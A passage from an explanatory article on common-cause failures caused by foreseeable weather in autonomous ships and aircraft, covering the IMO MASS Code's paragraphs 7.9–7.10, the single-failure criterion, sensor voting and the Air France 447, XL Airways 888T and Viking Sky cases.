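# Common-cause failures from foreseeable environmental conditions in autonomous systems

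## How one environmental condition can degrade several systems at once

A common-cause failure occurs when several items that engineers would otherwise treat as independent fail from a single cause. Autonomous ships, cars, drones and industrial machines depend on backups, such as a second sensor, a second radio link or another way of stopping. A backup helps only if it keeps working when the first item stops, and ordinary bad weather can weaken both at the same time.

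One example is a crewless cargo ship in heavy weather at night. Its master is ashore in a remote operations centre, from which people supervise or control the ship, and follows the voyage over a satellite link. The weather affects the ship in at least six ways.

- Its cameras have little light to work with, and spray on the lenses smears what there is.
- Its lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, receives many of those pulses back from raindrops and spray instead of from other vessels.
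- Its radar picks up echoes from waves and rain, and a small boat's echo can disappear among them.
- Its satellite link slows or drops out, because heavy rain absorbs part of the signal and the rolling hull swings the antenna off its target.
- Its steering holds a course less well, because waves push the bow around and at times lift the rudder partly out of the water.
- Its anchor may drag under the pull of wind and waves, even where the water is shallow enough to use it.

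Nothing in that list has broken, and a technician who tested the cameras, radar and antenna in port the next morning might find all of them in order. The problem is that the backups depend on one another. The designers may have planned to use the radar if the cameras failed, to ask the master ashore if the radar picture was confused, and to slow down and hold position, or anchor, if the link was lost. Each plan is sensible on its own, but each relies on something that the same storm is weakening.

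### Faults, failures and redundancy

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May 2026. The full text is an annex to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The Code defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can make an item fail, and a failure as the loss of the item's ability to perform its specified function. For example, a cracked cable in the steering gear is a fault that can cause a failure in which the rudder stops moving.

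An undamaged camera that is useless in the dark may or may not have failed, depending on the definition of failure. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method that DNV, a company that classifies and certifies ships, developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency. Under this method, a loss of function is a failure only "within the limits set for its intended use", so a daylight camera has not failed at night, because night is outside its limits. Under the Code's shorter definition, the answer depends on what function the designers specified. The ship has no usable picture in either case, but an engineer who estimates risk by counting broken parts will leave this loss out of the estimate.

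Redundancy means having more than one way to perform the same function. Two identical radars are redundant. A radar and a lidar that both detect nearby vessels are also redundant, and they are diverse because they work on different principles.

How much redundancy helps depends on the cause of the failure. Random hardware failures happen at unpredictable times, although engineers can measure how often they occur across many copies. If a solder joint in one of two rudder-angle sensors cracks after years of vibration, the other sensor is a good backup because its own joint will very probably crack at a different time.

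The Code defines a systematic failure as the consequence of inadequate work processes at any stage of a system's life. For example, if developers train the ship's image-recognition software almost entirely on daylight pictures, it will tend to miss unlit fishing boats, and a second camera running the same software will miss the same boats.

A systemic failure comes from the structure of the whole system, including interactions and dependencies that nobody foresaw. Suppose a ship's navigation software slows it down when visibility drops, as its designers intended. At low speed, less water flows past the rudder, so the steering weakens and the waves turn the ship broadside, even though every part has worked to specification.

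Although storms arrive by chance, their effects on equipment are not random failures, because they follow from earlier choices, such as where the antenna stands, which wavelengths the sensors use and which images the developers collected. The Code's paragraph 9.6.1 recommends redundant subsystems against component failures, "including systemic or systematic failures". This advice is sound only where the redundant subsystems differ, because two copies of a flawed design contain the same flaw.

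### The limits of the ship and the limits of its systems

The operational envelope describes where the ship as a whole can safely sail, in what waves and visibility, among how much traffic, with what radio coverage and in which mode of operation. An operational design domain is the range of conditions in which one system or function works as intended. (In the car industry, the same term usually means the conditions for the automated driving system as a whole.) The envelope includes the domains of all the relevant systems. According to IMO, it should mark out where the ship can operate safely in "all reasonably foreseeable degraded states".

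In a hypothetical example, a ship's lidar has a domain that ends at 10 millimetres of rain an hour, and the ship's envelope allows night voyages as long as two of its three sensor types (cameras, lidar and radar) remain within their domains. Rain of 15 millimetres an hour puts the lidar outside its domain, but the ship remains inside its envelope because the cameras and radar still work. The Code calls this a degraded state. If spray then covers the camera lenses, only the radar is left and the ship is outside its envelope. It should now enter a fallback state predefined for this situation, such as holding position at low speed. If the ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state, the Code calls this an unsafe state.

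Paragraph 8.3.3 explains degraded states in terms of a single system that leaves its domain, but a storm can push several systems out of their domains at once. Whether the ship is then in a degraded state or outside its envelope depends on whether someone analysed that combination beforehand. Each system should also be able to detect whether it is still within its domain. This is hard for a sensor because a camera image that shows nothing may come from an empty sea or a smeared lens.

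The Code's usage is not perfectly consistent. Paragraph 9.6.2 uses "fallback state" for a system that continues at reduced performance, which elsewhere in the Code would ordinarily be a degraded state. The distinction matters in practice because a degraded ship is still in normal operation, while a ship in a fallback state has left normal operation and has to recover.

### Common-cause failures and their neighbours

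Kvinnesland and colleagues take their definition of common-cause failures from a 2018 publication of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. It covers failures of several items that result from a single cause, where the items "would otherwise be considered independent of one another". Whether a failure meets this definition depends partly on what people assumed. Two lamps on one switch do not meet it when they go out together, because nobody considers them independent. Two navigation computers in separate rooms, with separate power supplies, may overheat on the same afternoon because both draw cooling air from the same sunlit deck. That is a common-cause failure, because the designers had counted the computers as independent. Much of the work of analysis consists of finding such assumptions before environmental conditions cause a failure.

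In RBAT, Kvinnesland and colleagues separate causal factors, which lie in the system under control, from enabling conditions, which must be present in the operation before a causal factor can lead to an accident. A storm acts as both because it degrades the sensors and creates the rough sea in which degraded sensors are dangerous. An analyst who records it only as an enabling condition may treat the sensor failures and the rough sea as unrelated, and so underestimate how often they occur together.

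Engineers often confuse common-cause failures with common-mode failures, in which several items fail in the same way. If salt spray whites out two identical cameras, the failures share both a cause and a mode. When the same storm darkens the camera picture, fills the radar picture with false echoes and silences the satellite link, one cause produces failures in different modes. Two pumps that both leak, one from corrosion and the other from a badly fitted seal, share a mode but not a cause. The mode matters for detection because a computer that compares two sensors detects a fault only when their readings differ, and sensors that fail in the same way can give the same wrong reading.

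In a cascading failure, one failure causes the next. For example, seawater enters a ventilation intake and stops one generator. The other generator takes over the whole load, overloads and stops too. The remedy is to break the link between the two failures, for instance by shedding less important loads before the second generator overloads. This would not help if seawater had entered both generators, which would instead need intakes that are better placed or in different places. One storm can easily produce both patterns, and an investigator may find it hard to tell afterwards which came first.

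Finally, independent failures sometimes coincide. For example, the radar's transmitter might wear out on the same night that a solder joint in the rudder-angle sensor cracks for an unrelated reason. An engineer can find the chance of losing both by multiplying the separate probabilities, which usually gives a tiny result, but this method is valid only for independent failures. Using it for the storm can give an answer that is wrong by orders of magnitude.

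### What paragraphs 7.9 and 7.10 of the MASS Code contain

Paragraph 7.9 of part II of the Code describes common-cause failures, although the Code's chapter on risk assessment never uses that term. Under it, designers choosing mitigation measures should consider both single failures and "foreseeable events within the OE" (the operational envelope) that may affect several systems at once. The measures "should consist mainly of independent mitigation layers, including predefined fallback states", with the number of layers proportional to the risk. A mitigation layer is a measure that stops an unsafe condition from becoming an accident. It is independent if neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer disables it.

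Paragraph 7.9 covers events that may "influence the performance" of the systems, so it applies when radar is cluttered as well as when it fails completely. However, it covers only events *within the envelope*. If a shipowner sets the envelope at four-metre waves, a literal reading excludes a storm with seven-metre waves, even though the ship could still meet one in mid-ocean. Other provisions then have to cover the storm, chiefly the rules on fallback states for a ship that leaves its envelope. The approving authority therefore has reason to examine where the envelope ends as closely as it examines the safeguards inside it.

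The phrase "proportional to the risk" does not specify a scale. Chapter 7 refers designers to several published methods, including RBAT, which has a way of scoring risk against the effectiveness of mitigation. The chapter also sets a benchmark, the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. This standard is fair but relative, because a crewed ship in the same storm also has a cluttered radar and a lookout who can see very little.

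Under paragraph 7.10, designers should first eliminate hazards "wherever possible through inherently safe design", which means removing or shrinking a hazard instead of adding a device to guard against it, and then mitigate what remains. A naval architect can't prevent a storm but can reduce the harm it could do, for example by designing a hull that rides safely when the engines stop. The paragraph also provides for verifying the mitigation measures under an approved test plan. An annex to the Code allows simulation as part of the testing but not as a replacement for full-scale tests. This is hard to satisfy for a combination of darkness, heavy rain and high waves, because testers can't control the weather.

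Other parts of the Code still rely on the older single-failure approach. Connectivity between ship and shore, for instance, should remain at capacity after a single failure. Two antennas on the same mast could meet that provision and still both lose the signal in a downpour, although under a neighbouring paragraph designers should also consider meteorological limits on the link. The link matters because, under the Code, a human master is always responsible for the ship and should have the means to intervene, and on a ship with nobody aboard those means depend on the link.

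### Scope and status

The MASS Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the threshold as 500 gross tonnage, and in its resolution the IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. The Code does not cover high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships in non-commercial service. It covers individual autonomous or remotely operated functions even when people on board handle the rest, so a crewed ship with automated navigation can come under paragraph 7.9. National authorities apply the Code where they judge that complying with existing rules is impracticable or insufficient.

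IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code at a session held from 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory code. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records that several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The Committee kept its target but accepted that it may have to revisit it, and DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) accordingly describes 2032 as the earliest date.

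In the meantime, IMO wants to learn from ships in service through an "experience-building phase". The Committee agreed in May to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework, and the Committee invited proposals for its next session. IMO also noted a view from the debate, relevant to the storm-bound ship, that the work does not yet sufficiently reflect connectivity and network governance and needs an analysis of network capacity. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the invitation to members, gives the dates of the next session as 14 to 18 December 2026. As of 5 December, therefore, the Committee has decided nothing further about the phase, and shipowners have no agreed form for reporting the events described in paragraph 7.9.

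## Designing for a single failure, and what it leaves out

The single-failure criterion is the design rule that a system must still work after any one component fails. The rule is much older than autonomous ships. Paragraph 7.9 of the MASS Code keeps it but adds events that affect several systems at once.

### What the criterion requires

In nuclear engineering, the single failure criterion requires a system to be "capable of performing its task in the presence of any single failure", according to *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015), a report for Canada's nuclear regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the criterion to each safety group, meaning all the equipment that has to act after a particular starting event, such as the break of a large cooling pipe.

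The rule is stricter than it sounds. A single failure includes its consequences, so if one electrical cabinet shorts and stops the two pumps it feeds, the designer must count that as one failure and show that the plant can withstand it. A valve that opens when it should stay shut also counts as a failure. Designers may exclude the failure of a passive component, such as a pipe, only if they can justify with high confidence that it is very unlikely. They must also assume that the single failure occurs in addition to everything the starting event has already disabled and any faults that tests can't detect.

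For weather, the damage from the starting event matters most. An analyst who names a storm as the starting event has to assume the loss of every system that the storm disables, plus one more. The criterion would be demanding if applied this way to the crewless cargo ship. But it protects only against events that somebody has listed, and Basic and Vrbanic warn that a fire, a flood or a human action can still defeat a system by causing several failures together.

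A system with two pumps, either of which is enough, meets the single-failure criterion only while both work. When one is shut down for maintenance, the other becomes a single point of failure, so nuclear plants limit how long a safety component may be out of service. Heavy rain can also put a ship's lidar out of service, but that outage is unplanned. Under the MASS Code, operators should be alerted when this happens, because IMO's examples of alerts include a critical system that has left its operational design domain or is about to.

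In aviation, the single-failure criterion is part of paragraph 25.1309 of the American and European rules for large aeroplanes. A catastrophic failure condition, one that would kill many people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. Regulators take "extremely improbable" to mean about once in a billion flight hours or less. Because both tests apply, a designer can't justify a single catastrophic failure by arguing that the part almost never breaks. The European rule has long included the single-failure test, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on guidance until it added the test to its own rule in 2024. Paragraph 25.1309 also requires essential equipment to perform as intended in the environmental conditions in which the aircraft operates.

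Ship designers have used the criterion mainly for dynamic positioning, in which a computer holds a ship in place with its thrusters, for example over an oil well. IMO's 2017 guidelines sort these ships into three classes. A class 1 ship may lose its position after a single fault. A class 2 ship should not lose it after a fault in any one active component, such as a generator or a thruster. For class 3, designers also have to assume that fire or flooding disables everything in any one compartment, which is effectively a common-cause failure.

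Class 2 and class 3 ships also run a program that continuously checks whether the thrusters left after the worst single failure could still hold the ship in position against the present wind, waves and current. If they could not, the program warns the crew, who can stop work while everything still functions. This applies the criterion unusually well because it tests the remaining equipment against present conditions. However, the program checks only thrust, and a ship may have plenty of thrust on a night when its sensors detect very little.

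### How two-out-of-three voting works

A spare sensor is useful only if a computer can identify which sensor is correct. It usually can't when there are only two and they disagree. Three sensors allow a vote, commonly two-out-of-three.

In the simplest version, each sensor gives a yes or a no. Suppose three gauges measure the pressure in a reactor, and the plant shuts down when at least two read too high. If one gauge sticks at a low reading, the other two still trigger the shutdown. If one sticks at a high reading, it can't cause a needless shutdown by itself. Two gauges can't provide both kinds of protection. If either gauge can shut the plant down, one faulty gauge can cause a needless shutdown, and if both have to agree, one faulty gauge can prevent a necessary one.

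Aircraft computers vote on numbers. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French authority that investigates air accidents, describes how the flight control computers of an Airbus A330 choose an airspeed. With invented readings, the steps are these:

1. The three sensors read 271, 272 and 274 knots. The computer uses the median, 272.
2. The first sensor blocks and its reading drops to 97. The median of 97, 272 and 274 is still 272, so the aircraft flies on undisturbed. Because 97 is too far from the other two readings, the computer rejects that sensor and uses the average of the remaining two, 273.
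3. A second sensor blocks and drops to 180, while the last one still reads 274. The computer has no majority to go by, so it rejects both and changes to a control mode with fewer automatic protections.

The A330's computers also change to the same reduced mode if the selected speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second, even if the sensors agree. This is presumably because an airliner in normal flight does not slow down that quickly.

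The vote can tolerate one bad reading, however bad it is. But suppose two sensors drift down slowly together until both read 200, while the third correctly reads 274. The median is now 200 and 274 is the outlier, so the computer discards the only working sensor. A vote gives the right answer only when the majority is right, and designers can expect that only if the sensors fail for unrelated reasons.

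### The case for the criterion

The main advantage of the single-failure criterion is that people can check it. For a system with 200 components, an analyst checks 200 cases, removing one component at a time and asking whether the system still works. Checking every pair would take 19,900 cases, and checking every group of three would take more than 1.3 million. Two analysts working separately from the same list should reach the same answer, and a surveyor can test many of the cases on board by pulling out a plug.

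The analyst also doesn't need failure probabilities, which helps with autonomous ships because few are in service and nobody has good figures for how often their lidars or navigation computers fail. If designers had to guess these probabilities, slightly optimistic guesses could make almost any ship look safe. A ship that loses its steering when one cable breaks fails the single-failure test regardless of how likely the break is thought to be.

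The criterion also covers the hardware failures that crews see most often. Pumps wear out, connectors corrode and solder joints crack, usually one at a time, and a fleet that can survive any one of these failures will avoid many accidents.

IMO also uses the criterion well beyond paragraph 7.9. It applies it to the link to shore (paragraph 17.2.5) and expects the system that monitors a ship's stability to withstand single points of failure. If the autonomous navigation system fails, it should be possible to operate the ship safely by other means. The fire chapter goes further, somewhat like class 3 of dynamic positioning. After a fire in any single compartment directly linked to the control of the ship, the ship should remain under control or enter a fallback state.

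All this makes the criterion worth keeping. To show that it is also sufficient takes a separate argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Components fail for unrelated reasons.
2. Two unrelated failures at the same time are rare enough to leave out.
3. When one component fails, the one that remains works in the conditions at hand.
4. Therefore, a system that survives any single failure is safe enough.

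A shared environment breaks the premise that components fail for unrelated reasons. Spray on one camera is a reason to expect spray on the camera beside it. It may still be rare for unrelated failures to happen together, but that does not show that related failures like these are rare.

The assumption that the remaining component can do the job may be false even when only one component has broken. Suppose a ship's lidar stops on a wet night because of a worn bearing. The designers planned for the radar to take over, but the weather has already cluttered the radar image. An analyst who removed the lidar from the analysis and concluded that the radar could replace it applied the criterion correctly, because the method classifies components only as working or failed.

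### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices* (Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2013), a review for the US Department of Energy, lists the accident as a common-cause failure, alongside the destruction of an Ariane 5 rocket and the disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant.

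The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. They feed three speed systems that, according to the BEA, "function independently of each other". Each system has its own probe and computer, and three separate units control the heaters that keep the probes free of ice. This design handles single failures well, since a dead computer or a broken heater would remove only one of the three speed measurements.

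At 35,000 feet, the aircraft flew through air that probably contained a high concentration of ice crystals. The crystals bounce off the outside of a probe without building up, but some enter the tube. If they arrive faster than the heater can melt them and the drain holes can clear them, they pile up inside and the measured pressure falls. Each probe had a heater and drains, but conditions that overwhelmed one probe were likely to overwhelm the others too. BEA found no malfunction in the units that controlled the heaters. Such a blockage generally clears by itself after a minute or two, and the probe then measures correctly.

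The errors affect more than the airspeed, because the computers also use the pressure from the Pitot probes to correct other measurements. In BEA's example, an A330's indicated airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97, and its indicated altitude drops by about 300 feet although the aircraft has not descended. The calculated wind changes from a 30-knot headwind to a 249-knot tailwind.

The probes on flight 447 blocked at slightly different times. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the speed on the standby instrument fell a few moments later. Because the measurements disagreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections, as intended. The captain was out of the cockpit, so the aircraft then depended on the two copilots. By the time he returned, about a minute and a half later, the aircraft had stalled. It hit the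 sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

BEA lists the copilots' inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall among the causes, and the loss of airspeed readings did not by itself make the aircraft impossible to fly. But the ice had disrupted all three speed measurements at about the same time, which left the crew as the next safeguard, with seconds to prepare. If the voting computers on a crewless ship failed in a storm, the next safeguard might be a master ashore, who would have to take over through a satellite link in the same storm.

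The News Tribune reported in July 2012 that aircraft makers had known for years of problems with certain types of Pitot tube. According to BEA, ice crystals can create conditions beyond those for which the probes are qualified. Passing the same qualification test gives no assurance that any of three probes will work in weather the test did not include.

### XL Airways Germany 888T

On 27 November 2008, six months before the loss of flight 447, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the crew of flight 888T were checking its systems. All seven people on board died.

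The sensors in this case measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall. The A320 has three of these sensors, small vanes that turn with the airflow, and its computers use their readings to stop the pilots from raising the nose too far.

In *Hands across the sea*, BEA investigators David and Sartorius (2011) trace the sensor failure to workers rinsing dust off the fuselage with water three days before the flight, without protecting the sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the maintenance manual calls for tape over the gaps around each sensor, and that the aircraft heats the vanes but not the inside of the sensor bodies. Water entered two of the sensors and froze while the aircraft cruised at 32,000 feet. Both vanes stopped within about two minutes, at roughly 4 degrees, a normal reading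 for that stage of the flight.

Albright, a writer on flight safety who reproduces the investigators' findings, records that two of the three sensors were blocked almost simultaneously and at matching angles, and that the monitoring system gave no warning. As the aircraft slowed and its nose rose, only the working sensor's vane turned, so the correct reading was the one that disagreed with the other two.

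If the computers take the median of the three readings, as the A330's do for airspeed, two vanes stuck at 3.8 and 4.2 degrees will always keep the selected angle between those values. The selected angle is 4.2 whether the third vane reads 5 degrees or 15. The check for sudden jumps that the A330 applies to airspeed would not help with such a fault, because a stuck vane produces no jump.

The account of the A320's computers outvoting the third sensor in this way is inferred from the investigators' findings, but a later incident supports it. In 2014 two angle-of-attack sensors stuck on an Airbus A321 (registration D-AIDP), and Pen Test Partners, a security-testing company, states that the voting algorithm discarded the one valid reading. This time the stuck sensors gave too high an angle, and the computers pushed the nose down. A maintenance message named the third sensor, which was working.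 On advice from technicians on the ground, the crew switched off the computer connected to it, found that this changed nothing and switched it on again. The technicians suggested only later that the other two sensors had frozen. The crew regained control and everyone survived.

The crew near Perpignan had less height to spare. They decided to test the stall protections at about 4,000 feet, far below the altitude in the Airbus manual, and let the speed fall while they waited for the protections to act. The stuck sensors had disabled the protections and made the minimum speeds on the display too low. A stall warning sounded at 99 knots, and the captain added thrust. But the tail stabiliser had moved automatically to its full nose-up position, and nobody moved it back. The captain lost control, and the recordings stopped 62 seconds after the first warning.

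The third sensor triggered the stall warning. BEA explains that the A330's stall warning depends on the highest valid angle of attack, so a single high reading can set it off. The A320's warning evidently did not require a majority of sensors to agree either. The third sensor's correct reading therefore warned the crew, but it was not enough to activate the protections that might have made the warning unnecessary.

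Voting made the failure on flight 888T worse because it turned two wrong readings into one that appeared reliable. The protections were useless, but as far as the crew could tell, the aircraft was still in its normal control mode. On flight 447, by contrast, the sensors disagreed, and the computers withdrew the protections and alerted the pilots. A simpler system that raised an alarm whenever any two sensors disagreed might have given the crew of flight 888T a reason to abandon the test. Voting suppresses that kind of alarm so that the aircraft can carry on when one reading differs.

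Voting may still have been a reasonable choice. If single sensor faults are much more common than matching faults in two sensors, alerting the crew to every disagreement would cause many needless interruptions. The investigators also criticise the improvised test and the crew's lack of training for it, so the sensor faults were not the only cause of the crash. One cross-check did detect the problem, because it compared an estimate that depended on the vanes with one that did not. The A320 estimates its weight both from the angle of attack and from the takeoff weight minus the fuel burned. When the two estimates diverged, the aircraft displayed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it.

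### What common-cause analysis adds

Defenders of the criterion can reply that aircraft designers do not rely on it alone, and they are right. Aviation practice, set out in ARP4761, a set of guidelines from the engineering society SAE International, adds a common-cause analysis with three parts:

- In a zonal analysis, engineers go through the aircraft one space at a time and ask how the equipment there could affect its neighbours. For example, a hydraulic pipe might leak onto the wiring of two computers that are separate on the circuit diagram. They also look for mistakes that mechanics could make in that space.
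- In a particular-risk analysis, they take an event from outside the systems concerned, such as a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning, hail or ice, and work out everything that it could disable.
- In a common-mode analysis, they go back to the places where the safety calculation treats failures as independent, and look for anything the items share, such as software, a manufacturer, a maintenance procedure or exposure to heat.

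Done well, this work would catch the two navigation computers that overheat because they draw air from the same sunlit deck. It would also have identified the basic hazards in both accidents, which people already knew about. The A330's designers knew that ice could block a Pitot probe, so they gave every probe a heater and drains. The A320's maintenance manual specified tape to keep water out of the sensors. Each precaution applied to all three sensors, so when there were more ice crystals than the heaters could melt, or workers left out the tape, more than one sensor lost its protection.

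Common-cause analysis is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions about how severe conditions will get and how people will behave. Tests depend on similar assumptions. David and Sartorius report that sensors could be tested for waterproofing in a different installation from the one on the aircraft. They call this a safety loophole, although it did not contribute to the accident. The FAA extended its icing rules to cover ice crystals in 2014, five years after the loss of flight 447.

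Particular-risk analysis usually covers one kind of event at a time, and it works best when the event does definite damage, as a burst tyre does. The storm in the first section combines several conditions and may damage nothing. An analyst could treat "a storm at night" as a single particular risk and trace all its effects through the ship, but somebody has to think of the combination and decide how bad each part of it will be.

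Nobody can analyse every combination of hazards, so standards have to set a limit. ASTM's *WK98686*, a proposed revision to one of its standards, clarifies that designers need to mitigate multiple hazards only when these result from a single common-cause failure. This keeps the work manageable, but it relies heavily on designers recognising the common cause. Under such a rule, a designer who lists heavy rain, high waves and a lost satellite link as three separate hazards could mitigate each one properly and never consider what happens when they occur together.

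## Which environmental conditions count as foreseeable

Under paragraph 7.9 of the IMO's MASS Code, designers should consider "foreseeable events" that may affect several systems at once, but the Code's chapter of definitions does not include "foreseeable". This matters because designers build safeguards only against the conditions they list as foreseeable.

A condition can reasonably be defined as foreseeable if competent people, using the knowledge available when they design or review a system, could identify it as something the system may meet during its life. This includes conditions the designers failed to look for, such as storm waves documented in a wave atlas they never consulted.

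### Rare conditions and conditions outside the envelope

A foreseeable condition can be rare. It can also be unexpected, meaning that it does not appear in the forecast or plan for a particular voyage. It can even lie outside the operational envelope, because the designers and the approving authority set those limits to define where the ship may operate.

Suppose a crewless cargo ship is allowed to sail in waves of up to four metres and is about to leave on a summer crossing with a calm forecast.

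| Condition | Frequent on this route? | Expected on this crossing? | Inside the envelope? | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three-metre waves | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seven-metre waves | No | No | No | Yes |

The seven-metre waves are foreseeable because wave records show they occur on the route. The chance of meeting them increases with time in service. If waves of a given height occur in one year out of 100 on average, and the years are independent, the chance of meeting them at least once in 25 years of service is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent.

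Paragraph 8.4.1 of the Code provides for fallback states to address conditions "identified at the design stage" that might take a ship outside its envelope. Designers can identify those conditions only if their list includes conditions beyond the envelope.

Which conditions are foreseeable also changes as people learn more. Before 1982, few people in aviation thought volcanic ash could stop every engine on an airliner. That June, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into an ash cloud near Java at night and lost all four engines, although the crew restarted them and landed. Ash has been a foreseeable condition for aircraft designers ever since. A list of foreseeable conditions therefore needs a date and regular review.

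### How designers list conditions

Analysts using RBAT work from a checklist of enabling conditions. Kvinnesland and colleagues list its twelve environmental entries: strong currents, strong winds, reduced visibility, large waves, green seas (solid water coming over the deck), heavy icing, floating ice, tsunami, lightning, and onshore floods, landslides and earthquakes. The onshore events presumably matter because they could disable a port or a remote operations centre.

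For each phase of the voyage, the analyst gives every relevant condition an exposure level, which is later used in a risk score. Measured by duration, exposure is low if the condition is present for less than 1 per cent of operating time, medium from 1 to 10 per cent and high above that. A checklist like this is useful for rare events. Few people planning a ferry route would think of a tsunami unprompted, but if the table has a row for it, somebody has to decide whether it is relevant.

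The checklist has no row for darkness. An analyst could put it under reduced visibility, but darkness and fog are different problems. A searchlight helps at night, but in fog it mostly illuminates the fog instead of the objects behind it.

Designers use weather and sea-state records to give the entries numbers. These records usually describe waves by their significant height, which is the average height of the highest third. The highest single wave in a storm lasting several hours is commonly almost twice the significant height, so a ship with a limit of four metres significant height should be able to withstand single waves of nearly eight metres. If the designers read "four metres" as the height of the largest wave, they will build a much weaker ship.

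ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise without anything breaking. It uses "triggering condition" to mean, roughly, a specific condition in a driving scenario that exposes a weakness in the system and so causes hazardous behaviour. For example, a low sun behind a white lorry may leave a camera with too little contrast to detect the lorry. Carmakers can look for such conditions by starting from the weakness, here low contrast, and asking where on the road it could matter.

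The two methods find different conditions. An analyst using RBAT's checklist asks what strong wind would do to the ship, while an engineer looking for triggering conditions asks when the ship's camera would lose contrast. The engineer might think of harbour lights reflecting off wet paint, which weather records don't include. ISO 21448 also has a category for hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet, which developers try to shrink through analysis and testing. Many of these scenarios are foreseeable in the sense used here, because a reasonable search would find them.

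### Combined conditions and joint exposure

Heavy weather and darkness are each ordinary at sea, but an analyst who assesses them separately could miss a failure that occurs when they combine. A ship might cope with high waves because its cameras can pick out small boats that the radar loses among the echoes, and with darkness because the radar picture is clear on a calm night. On a rough night, both sensors could miss a fishing boat.

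RBAT's procedure can make such a pair harder to notice. When analysts study one function, they assume that all related functions, including the power supply, work as intended. They examine essential functions such as power separately. This keeps each scenario manageable, but a storm that disrupts the navigation system may weaken the steering at the same time.

RBAT's twelve environmental conditions can be combined into 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, but many of these combinations are pointless to analyse, such as floating ice with an onshore landslide. As in aviation's particular-risk analysis, it is easier to start with a whole event, such as a winter gale, and then add ordinary conditions that may coincide with it, such as darkness or heavy traffic.

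Designers can then estimate the joint exposure, the share of operating time in which all the conditions are present. For two conditions A and B, the rule is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

If conditions A and B are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B). Suppose, with invented figures, that waves exceed four metres for 5 per cent of the year and it is dark for 50 per cent. If the two are independent, the ship spends 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5 per cent of the year, or about 219 hours, in high waves at night.

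But storms are more common in winter, when the nights are long. The next table divides the year into halves and treats waves and darkness as independent within each half.

| Period | High waves | Darkness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter half | 9% | 70% | 6.3% |
| Summer half | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Whole year | 5% | 50% | 3.3% |

The joint exposure rises to 3.3 per cent, or about 289 hours a year, a third more than the estimate from yearly averages. For a ship that sails only in winter, it is 6.3 per cent, two and a half times that estimate.

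The yearly correction is modest because darkness is common. Even if every storm came at night, the joint exposure could not exceed 5 per cent, twice the independent figure. The error can be much larger when both conditions are uncommon. Suppose heavy rain falls for 4 per cent of the year, and waves exceed four metres during 40 per cent of those hours because the same storms bring both. The joint exposure is then 0.04 × 0.40 = 1.6 per cent, eight times the 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.2 per cent expected if rain and high waves were independent.

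Adding darkness widens the gap again. Multiplying the three yearly averages gives 0.1 per cent, or about 9 hours a year. In the correlated case, 66 per cent of the hours with high waves are dark (3.3 divided by 5). If the same holds when it is also raining hard, all three conditions coincide about 1.06 per cent of the time (0.016 × 0.66), or roughly 93 hours a year. This moves the exposure from low to medium in RBAT's terms.

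Designers with hourly records can avoid these assumptions by counting the hours in which rain and waves both exceeded their limits, then using the date and position to calculate which of those hours were dark. Without such records, designers can still put an upper bound on how often the conditions coincide, because a combination can't be more common than its rarest condition. In this example, the upper bound is 4 per cent.

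### Viking Sky

On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all power in a storm off Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast, with 1,374 people on board. It came within about a ship's length of running aground, according to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024).

Three of the ship's four diesel generators were in working order. Each engine had a tank of lubricating oil beneath it, and a pump drew the oil through a suction pipe. The tanks held too little oil, so when the ship pitched and rolled, the oil moved away from the pipe openings and the pumps drew in air. The oil pressure dropped, and the engines' protection systems shut them down. Cruise Industry News (2019) reported that all three stopped within 19 minutes of each other. The crew dropped both anchors, but they did not hold. Both propulsion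 motors were not working until 39 minutes after the blackout, when the ship could make slow headway.

The storm that Viking Sky met was plainly foreseeable. The Accident Investigation Board Norway (2019), now the NSIA, recorded winds of 22 to 25 metres a second and a significant wave height of 9 to 10 metres, both as forecast. According to the investigators' main findings, reprinted in IIMS's *NSIA report into Viking Sky investigation published*, the ship's motion was "significantly below the design criteria" when the first engine shut down, so any competent list of conditions for the ship would have included such a sea.

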